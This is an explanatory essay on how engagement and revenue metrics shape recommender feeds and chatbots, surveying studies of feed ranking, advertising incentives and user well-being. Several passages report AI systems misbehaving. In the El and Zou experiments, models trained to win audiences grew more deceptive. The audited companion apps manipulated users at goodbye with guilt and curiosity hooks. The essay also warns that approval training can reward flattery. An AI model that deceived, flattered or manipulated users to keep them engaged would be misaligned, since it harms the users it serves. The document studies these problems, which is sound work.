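### Several metrics, with limits

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using several metrics without merging them into one score. Manipulating several metrics at once is harder than manipulating one, and one metric can expose the gaming of another. In the 2000s, for example, official figures showed that English hospitals saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been seen that quickly. Thomas and Uminsky also want companies to interview users, to find problems that the companies haven't noticed and so can't yet measure.

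A feed still has to rank posts. It can do this without adding all the metrics together by maximising one and setting limits, often called guardrails, that the others may not cross. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation service, maximising revenue and engagement quality lowered utility from 16 to 14.1. If the company keeps diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the same optimisation ends with a utility of 19.7, close to the best possible 20. Even with the limits at 3, it ends at 18.8.

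The limits can therefore be rough, but they protect only the things they cover. If the company protects diversity but leaves out well-being, well-being still falls to 0. Satisfaction surveys have similar gaps. YouTube observes that some viewers are very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore has human evaluators judge the accuracy of videos, trains a model on their verdicts and demotes videos that the model classes as borderline, even if viewers like them.

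A guardrail also fails if nobody can tell when the system has crossed it. Suppose each of 20 updates lowers well-being by 0.01 standard deviations. Each update would probably pass a test with 10,000 answers per group, but together they would lower well-being by 0.2 standard deviations. The company could detect that total drop with only about 400 answers per group if it had kept some users on the original version throughout.

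### Effects that build up over months

Chatbots have a similar problem, because raters usually judge one reply at a time. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot about a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer, and a rater may well prefer it to a more challenging one. But hearing it for weeks can keep the user from facing the likely truth.

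Suppose, using invented numbers, that the user asks once a day. Each reassuring reply adds 1 point of comfort that day but makes every later day worse by 0.1 points, because the user puts off a decision. After 10 days the user is ahead by 5.5 points, but after 30 days they are behind by 13.5. A rater who judged the comfort in any single exchange would give every reply the same good score.

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that satisfying replies could conceal gradual damage to people's thinking skills, relationships, emotional resilience and sense of agency. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists using AI in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Some of the wider social harms they describe are speculative, and only trials of chatbot use can show how common any of these effects are. But even if the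 effects are rare, measuring users' satisfaction with each reply could miss them, and so could checking replies one at a time for compliance with written principles.

Anderson and colleagues propose asking willing users, days or weeks after a conversation, about regret, clarity or progress towards their goals. Researchers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train models on them only after validating the measures. Larger studies would also use standard well-being scales.

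The difficulty is knowing which replies to reward. A user who reports regret after three months may have received hundreds of replies, and may also have changed jobs or fallen out with a friend. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive:

- **Markers in single replies.** Graders check for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping the user consider another person's perspective or offering sympathy without endorsing their view. Researchers would still have to show that these features lead to better outcomes.
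- **Forecasts of the outcome.** A model learns to predict how a conversation will turn out from its early part, and each reply earns the change it makes to the forecast. If the forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and then falls back, the rewards cancel out. A chatbot therefore can't accumulate reward by repeating a promising step, as the hypothetical therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder did. But the forecast will reproduce any flaw in the outcome measure.
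- **Comparisons of whole conversations.** Training favours conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity. Nobody has to work out which reply was responsible, but someone has to follow users for long enough to collect the outcomes.

A company can also assign users at random to two versions of a chatbot and follow both groups, which avoids the need to trace outcomes to individual replies. The comparison would show which version served people better, though not why. Denton and colleagues note that diary studies and long-running panels are hard to scale and usually produce findings too late to influence a model's development.

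### Who decides what counts as well-being

A company that optimises for well-being has to decide what well-being means, and standards differ between people and cultures. In a Partnership on AI post, Stray points out that Facebook surveyed users to train its 2018 system but did not ask them which metric it should pursue. Stray thinks the people affected should have the most say in choosing the measure, but admits it isn't obvious how to ask a billion users which one they want. Some of those affected may not be users, such as people stuck in traffic caused by a ride-sharing service.

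*STELA* tries a smaller version of this with rules for AI systems. In four stages, researchers drew up rules with members of particular communities and compared them with rules written by developers. Such groups can raise concerns a company has missed, but they can't settle what to do when communities disagree.

For chatbots, Anderson and colleagues would let each user choose more for themselves. An optional mode would aim for long-term well-being, and people could ask for a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. Giving users this control answers much of the charge of paternalism, although they concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Making the mode optional also limits what it can achieve, because the people who most need to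 hear disagreement may be the least likely to ask for it.

Follow-up questions also raise a privacy problem, because a company would be collecting reports about people's relationships and regrets. Anderson and colleagues want it to collect as little as possible, and only from volunteers, which brings back the problem of who replies. A chatbot rewarded when users said their lives had improved might also learn to talk them into saying so. An independent researcher could instead ask the questions and check the answers against things that are harder for the chatbot to inflate through persuasion, such as whether the user slept, saw friends or finished the course they had signed up for.

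## The case that revenue is the root of the problem

Better measures of welfare help users only if companies act on them. One view is that companies often know their metrics serve users badly but keep using them because those metrics track revenue. Facebook partly fits this view, since it kept protecting its "meaningful social interactions" metric after its own staff had found problems with it.

Better data would be enough for the well-meaning company that Kleinberg and colleagues imagine, but a company that profits from the harm could have perfect data and still do nothing. People who hold the revenue view therefore want to change how such a company makes money.

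### From income to reward

A subscription business earns more the longer people stay subscribed. ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan, costs $8 a month in the US, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then pays for ten months, or $80. If only 5% cancel each month, the average subscriber pays for twenty months, or $160.

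Retention is very valuable to a company, but it is slow to observe, so the company may judge its chatbot by session length instead. Engineers might then reward the chatbot for replies that keep people talking. Such replies can reasonably predict longer sessions, and longer sessions can reasonably predict retention, but no one has to ask whether users are better off.

Advertising ties revenue more directly to usage, because every extra answer is another place to show an ad. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that some buyers were offered ChatGPT ads for as little as $15 per thousand views, or 1.5 cents each. If every answer carried one ad at that price, dragging a question out from one answer to four would raise the revenue from it from 1.5 cents to 6 cents.

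### Paying for the task that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic economic analysis of this problem. In its model, an employer hires someone to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. A bonus for a measured task makes the person work harder on it, but also draws their attention away from the other tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and commercial building contracts often include one. A homeowner also wants courtesy, helpful advice and attention to detail, which are hard to measure, and a builder with a deadline bonus would neglect them.

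They prove that in some cases the best bonus is zero. Suppose a worker will happily put in a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between tasks because all are equally tiring. Suppose also that the job is worthless if the unmeasured task goes undone. The employer should then pay a fixed wage, even if the worker isn't averse to risk.

Suppose a product team willingly works 40 hours a week. It spends q hours on the quality of a chatbot's answers, which nobody can measure, and e hours on features that lengthen sessions. The value to the company is √(q × e). On a fixed salary, the team spends 20 hours on each, as its manager asks, for a value of 20. The company then adds a bonus for session length. The team now works 50 hours, but each hour spent on quality reduces its bonus, so it spends all 50 on session length and the value falls to 0. A smaller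 bonus would also reduce q to zero.

Real tasks usually compete less fiercely than this, and some bonus is then worth paying. If the measure is exact, the best rate is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d.

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. With B₁ = 3, B₂ = 4 and d = 0.5, the best bonus is 1. It falls to zero at d = 0.75. At d = 0.9 it is negative, so the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is useful.

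The employer in this model suffers when quality falls, so it has a reason to keep bonuses low. But according to the revenue argument, a company may lose little when its users are worse off. Suppose a unit of quality is worth 4 to users and the company together, but the company receives only 1 of that. At d = 0.5, it will set the bonus at 2.5 instead of 1. The company has not misjudged its metric, and more information about its users' welfare would not change its decision.

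The analysis applies even more strongly to a training algorithm than to employees, because employees often care about doing good work whether or not anyone pays for it, while training adjusts a system only according to its score.

### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from competition for an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people with different life stories, who compared pairs of messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

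Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about products, candidates and articles that were not used in training. In the table, "deceptive" means misrepresenting the product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
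| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78.

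Most of the increases are small. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, and its win rate hardly changed. The most striking increase was in its social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled, but Llama won more readers on the same task while becoming more accurate. The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater because it pairs some gains with harms from a different model or training method. For sales, it pairs a 6.3% gain with a 14% rise in misrepresentation, but the training method that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

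El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and education instead of life stories. Training again improved win rates, and populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches again became more common on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The evidence is therefore strongest for populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches.

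People also chose the trained Llama's product description over the original in 56% of 925 comparisons. But they were judging only the descriptions, and a buyer who received a case made of a different material than described might return it. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise false claims, which might reduce the effect. A seller who looked only at sales would see the improvement but miss the extra deception, at least until buyers complained.

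### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps let users have ongoing conversations with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. Two coders classified the replies.

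Across the five commercial apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. Some suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot ("I exist solely for you") or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It focuses on well-being, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

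The result for Flourish best supports the revenue argument, but Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in purpose as well as income. The rates for the commercial apps also do not closely follow their business models. Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five, well below Replika, which carried none. The audit also cannot show that any company trained its chatbots to behave this way. A model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce clingy goodbyes even if it was never rewarded for them.

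The effect on users is clearer, because De Freitas and colleagues tested it in a randomised experiment. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 people said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Those who got the neutral reply stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages for those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Even the least effective tactic, the plea of neglect, kept people for 42 seconds.

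Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led some people to write back. Enjoyment did not account for the extra time. People repeated their wish to leave in 75% of the 250 reviewed conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, but engagement data would record all of this as longer sessions.

### How AI assistants earn money

General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT have more varied sources of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and fees from developers who use its models. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, many of them on the free plan. Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* reports that Grok, the assistant built into X, had 117 million users, of whom only about 1.9 million paid for its SuperGrok plans.

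Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once described advertising as a "last resort". The company launched ads in February 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported in October that the platform had more than 100,000 advertisers and covered 83 countries. OpenAI's finance chief put ad sales at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). That is still a small part of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026.

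ChatGPT's ads depend on what people say to it. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs the auction for the ad space. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, according to OpenAI's help page. Subscribers to Plus and the more expensive plans see no ads, and free users can avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day.

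OpenAI's advertising principles include the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company also promises that ads will not influence answers and that it will put users' trust ahead of revenue. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI had already said that less time spent in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and had introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

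Separating ads from answers resembles a remedy that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. They find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong incentives for the first don't distort work on the second. Similarly, a company can reward the system that selects ads for clicks without ever rewarding the model that writes the answers for them. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how users could trust a model that a company had trained to generate ad revenue. If OpenAI keeps its promise, its model is not trained that way.

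But a company can stop targeting time spent and still want people to come back more often. Gizmodo, citing the *New York Times*, reported that OpenAI executives declared a "code orange" in October 2025. They were worried about competition and thought a safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, so they set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year's end. That goal is consistent with everything OpenAI has said about time spent, but it puts pressure on the people who train and release the model similar to that of a time-spent target.

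### How profit can protect users

Manipulation can lose a company more money than it makes if it drives customers away. A ChatGPT Go subscriber is worth $160 when 5% cancel each month, but would be worth $133 if an irritating tactic raised cancellations to 6%. OpenAI would need about 1,800 extra ad views per subscriber, at 1.5 cents each, to make up the difference. Every reply also costs money to generate, so a company that charges a flat fee saves money when it solves a problem in one answer instead of four.

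Advertising depends partly on trust. Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’* argues that what people tell ChatGPT is valuable to advertisers because users believe the answers are not for sale, and that too many ads would damage both that belief and the value. It adds that advertisers will stop paying if the ads never change what anyone does.

Competition can also push a company to improve its product. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed OpenAI's advertising plans so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. In Donnelly and colleagues' shopping experiment, a retailer that gave some weight to its own profit still left shoppers better off.

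De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulation drives customers away. They showed 1,137 people a goodbye exchange from a fictional chatbot app and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a plea of neglect and 74 after the chatbot pretended to grab the user by the arm. A company that used those tactics would gain less than a minute of extra use and risk its reputation.

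The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" message, carried no such penalty. The average after it was 43, which is not statistically different from the average after the neutral reply. People recognised the message as somewhat manipulative, but they were no more inclined to leave or to warn others. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, so months of such messages might have a different effect. Still, the result suggests that companies lose business over manipulation that annoys people, but not over subtler manipulation. The same would apply to harm that users enjoy at the time, such as flattery, or that they never trace back to the product.

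Revenue is also not the only source of bad metrics, since a charity that earns nothing from its users could misread those users too. Revenue better explains why a company keeps a metric after its own staff have shown that it does harm.

### Laws that change the incentive

El and Zou point out that the public usually bears the harm from deception and disinformation, and that companies may pay only when a court finds them liable. Lawmakers have started to change this for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue. The reminders don't prevent a chatbot from sending a message that delays someone's exit by 80 seconds, and legislators removed a provision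 from an early draft that would have required operators to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use.

Older consumer law addresses some of the same problems. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and El and Zou based their test for misleading sales pitches on it. The pitch that invented a silicone case could plausibly break that law. A chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" is harder to classify, because it makes no claim about a product. De Freitas and colleagues note that Character.ai and Chai have both faced legal disputes, and they suggest that coercive replies to a user's goodbye add to a company's legal risk.

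Other cases concern social media feeds. In October 2023, dozens of US states sued Meta, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scroll and autoplay, breached the EU's Digital Services Act. Such cases target features that prolong use, and a company that loses one can remove the feature and look for another way to increase usage.

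Disclosure rules address the metric more directly. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. A platform can comply by saying that it considers what a person has watched and liked, without publishing the weights in its formula or the metric a team must raise to launch a change. At YouTube, according to Bergen and Shaw, the recommender's metrics also helped determine staff pay, so a rule aimed at incentives would have to make companies disclose that too.

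## Do feeds ranked by engagement give users what they value?

The competing views of proxy metrics lead to different predictions about social media feeds. If people's choices are a good guide to what they want, users should say they prefer a feed ranked by engagement to a chronological one. If impulse drives much of what people do, as in the divided-preference model, ranking by engagement should raise use much more than it raises the value users report. That gap should be widest for posts that provoke a quick reaction.

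The theorems about incomplete metrics predict that ranking by engagement will damage whatever the ranking leaves out, such as civility. They also imply that once a feed is close to its maximum engagement, a company can restore civility only by giving up some engagement. People who blame revenue for the problem expect companies to refuse to give up that engagement. People who want to measure welfare more directly expect a feed ranked by users' own judgements to serve users better.

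Researchers outside the platforms have tested several of these predictions with browser extensions, which can record or rearrange a person's feed without the company's help.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's ranking in February 2023. The company has since changed its system, so the figures describe an earlier version.

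The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations.

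| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. They made readers feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

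If a reader saw one random tweet from each timeline, and ratings followed bell curves, the tweet from the engagement-ranked timeline would be the angrier one about 63% of the time. The reader would prefer it about 52% of the time, or 45% if both tweets were political.

Stated preference favoured ranking by only 0.06, although ranking had greatly increased use in Twitter's own long-running experiment. This fits the idea that ranking appeals more to impulse than to considered judgement. The political result fits even better, since ranking increased anger most among political tweets and users placed less value on the political tweets it chose.

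The audit does not show that ranking served people badly overall. Users had chosen the accounts in the chronological timeline themselves, so even a small improvement on it is meaningful. Readers of the ranked tweets felt happier (by 0.12) but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, and a hedonist would have to weigh the added happiness against the added distress. Someone may also be glad to have read an infuriating tweet about a new law without wanting more like it.

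### A feed built from stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a feed of tweets that users said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets shown to a person 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then kept the top ten. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than the feed ranked by Twitter, with less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. Users were bound to prefer it because their own ratings selected it, but its calmer tone is informative because nobody had ranked the tweets for calm.

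However, the new feed became less hostile mainly by dropping tweets from the other side. It showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on opponents as before. Its effect on readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

A small change to the rules largely removed this drawback. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the first version broke ties at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

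All these feeds drew on about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. A platform could search a much larger pool, but it would have to predict most of the ratings, as survey-trained rankings do. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall.

### Changing the feed for days or weeks

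In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied people using their own feeds rather than judging twenty tweets in a survey. They used a browser extension to change what 1,256 American users of X saw for a week during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. In one experiment the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed, and in another it added extra ones.

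The researchers were mainly interested in affective polarisation, which is hostility toward people who support the opposing party. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), people who saw fewer flagged posts rated the other party 2.1 points higher than a control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 points lower. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts reported 5 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness, out of 100. They did not report feeling calmer or more excited. In the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week, there was no significant difference in emotions.

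Engagement did not change significantly in either experiment. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that a platform would lose little engagement, if any, but their data are also consistent with a moderate loss. People shown fewer flagged posts liked 4.2% of the posts they saw, compared with 5.0% in the control group, and the study was too small to determine whether that difference was real.

Earlier experiments had found no effect on polarisation. In the best known, a 2020 trial, researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social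 media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers, describes two related experiments with the same result. One reduced content from sources that shared users' politics, and the other reduced reshared posts.

One explanation is that chronological order changes many things at once, some for the better and some for the worse, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed only the posts they expected to do harm. Another is that turning off an algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects.

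Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the second explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

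Turning the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Turning it off had no comparable effect on their views. The algorithm promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as Meta's did, would miss this effect. The Twitter audit has the same problem, because the algorithm had helped shape which accounts each person followed, and the chronological timeline drew on those accounts.

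Neither change affected affective polarisation or people's reported well-being. The well-being result is more relevant to individual welfare, because a new opinion about immigration or Ukraine is not in itself a gain or a loss to the person who holds it. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more but did not report higher well-being.

### Five alternative rankings

Chronological order is a crude alternative to ranking by engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternatives that were more carefully designed, three of which came from a competition among researchers. They randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to one of the five or to a control group for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election.

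- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that software classed as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict party stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery.
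- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

Diverse Approval is the clearest example of bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on both sides of a divide would value. A language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable, interesting and engaging the average member of each party would find a post. The lower of the two estimates became the post's score, and only posts that scored at least 3 could enter the feed. A post estimated at 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans would therefore be excluded, while a post estimated at 3 for both could enter, despite its lower average. X uses a similar rule in Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts.

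The next table shows each ranking's effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarisation | Experiences on the platforms | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
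| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

The fall in polarisation is real but very small. Stray and colleagues compare it with the long-term US trend, in which the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other has grown by about 0.6 points a year. Their rankings narrowed that gap by 1.5 points, equal to about two and a half years' growth. But the average gap was 40 points, and the 1.5-point change is significant only at the 10% level. About half of the fall in their polarisation index seems to have come from people rating their own party less warmly.

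Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7%) and 0.20 on Reddit (about 11%), but rose by 0.32 on X (about 11%). The changes in minutes are small because participants spent only a few minutes a day on each site in their desktop browsers. Total time across the three sites fell by about 2%, which is not significant at the 5% level.

Engagement rose on X, which counts against the idea that making a feed more civil must reduce engagement. That trade-off applies only when a feed is already close to its maximum engagement, and X's apparently was not. On Facebook, time spent fell, which fits the expected trade-off better. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team says in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it does not know why the platforms differed.

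The measure of experiences combines four questions about whether, in the previous two weeks, people had made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, and news is often unpleasant. The decline is therefore hard to interpret as a loss of welfare, since someone who reads about a flood may report a negative experience and still want to know about it.

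The extension worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed it, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign, however, that dropout differed between groups.

The team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. It would reach phones, people who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what the ranking rewarded. Their adaptation could also go wrong, as it did with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions". Publishers might learn to write posts that a language model rates as bridging but readers find empty.

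### A bedtime reminder that increased late-night use

These experiments changed the ranking rule. A company can instead keep the rule and add something helpful to the feed, but a ranking system that learns from behaviour will also learn from how users respond to the addition.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in spring 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., for a random tenth of users, the ranking system raised these clips' scores until the user had received one. Everyone else got the usual ranking.

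In the group with the bonus, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks later, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Yet only 18% of that group received at least one clip, compared with 2% of the others, and a typical user's feed contained about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what they call forced exploration. A system that underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos will rarely show them any, and so will collect little evidence of its mistake. In their model, m₀ is the system's current estimate of how much of its feed should go to a category, and θ is what the user would like. New evidence receives a weight ω between 0 and 1, and on average moves the estimate to

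m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ.

Because changing the feed has drawbacks, the system does so only if its estimate moves by more than some threshold. In an invented example, m₀ is 0.1, θ is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.05. Ordinary viewing provides little evidence, so ω might be 0.1, which moves the estimate by only 0.02 and leaves the feed unchanged. The campaign puts celebrity clips in front of people who seldom saw them, which might raise ω to 0.5. The estimate then moves by 0.1, and the system starts to show more celebrity videos. It keeps doing so after the bonus ends because its estimate has changed.

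Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations for games rose by 3.9% and for anime by 2.5%, while the share for books fell by 2.4%. Categories that appeared more often in the feeds of celebrity fans gained more. The campaign's ranking change did not cover live streams, and time spent on them stayed the same, so the clips probably did not just make people like the app more.

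The researchers could not inspect the platform's model, so they could only infer the mechanism. They expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large for one short video, with late-night use rising by 93% among people who received a clip because of the bonus.

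Luo and colleagues did not measure users' welfare. The campaign was meant to help people sleep, but those awake at 3 a.m. now had a more appealing reason to stay up. A defender of revealed preference could still say that the system had discovered what people enjoy and was serving them better. A company running such a campaign would need to measure sleep as well as use, and to keep measuring after the campaign ends.

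### Good for the user, good for society

These studies give only weak evidence on whether engagement ranking is good for individual users. It makes people use a feed more, but Twitter users valued the posts it chose only slightly more than those in a chronological feed, and valued the political posts it chose less than chronological ones. This is a reason not to treat extra use as proof of extra value, but it is far from showing that engagement ranking makes people's lives worse.

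The results on well-being give only limited reassurance. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled effect runs from about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations. This rules out a sizeable average effect of the rankings tested, but those rankings altered only a few minutes of desktop use a day. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, a simple comparison among the roughly 1,200 people who began on the chronological feed could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations or more. Both experiments also compared one feed with another, so they cannot show whether people would be better off doing something else with that time.

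A feed's effects on society are separate from its effects on the user, because a hostile post often harms someone other than its reader. A person may enjoy an attack on the other political party, want more like it on reflection, and be no less happy for having read it, so measuring that person's welfare better would not reveal a problem. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences, and attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. Add News reduced polarisation but worsened people's reported experiences.

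The two aims do not always conflict. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by about as much as Add News, with no significant change in people's experiences or well-being. Time spent rose by about half a minute a day on X but fell on Facebook, so a company that judged it by engagement alone would have adopted it on X and rejected it on Facebook.

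## Does training on users' approval reward harmful replies?

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seem closer than clicks to what a chatbot's developer wants to know, and they cost almost nothing to collect. However, people usually rate a reply before acting on it, so the rating can't reflect how the advice turned out. They also rate replies that praise them or take their side in a quarrel, so their ratings may reward flattery.

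If approval is a good proxy for users' welfare despite these weaknesses, training on it should mainly make chatbots more helpful. Otherwise, it should favour replies that please users now but leave them worse off later.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

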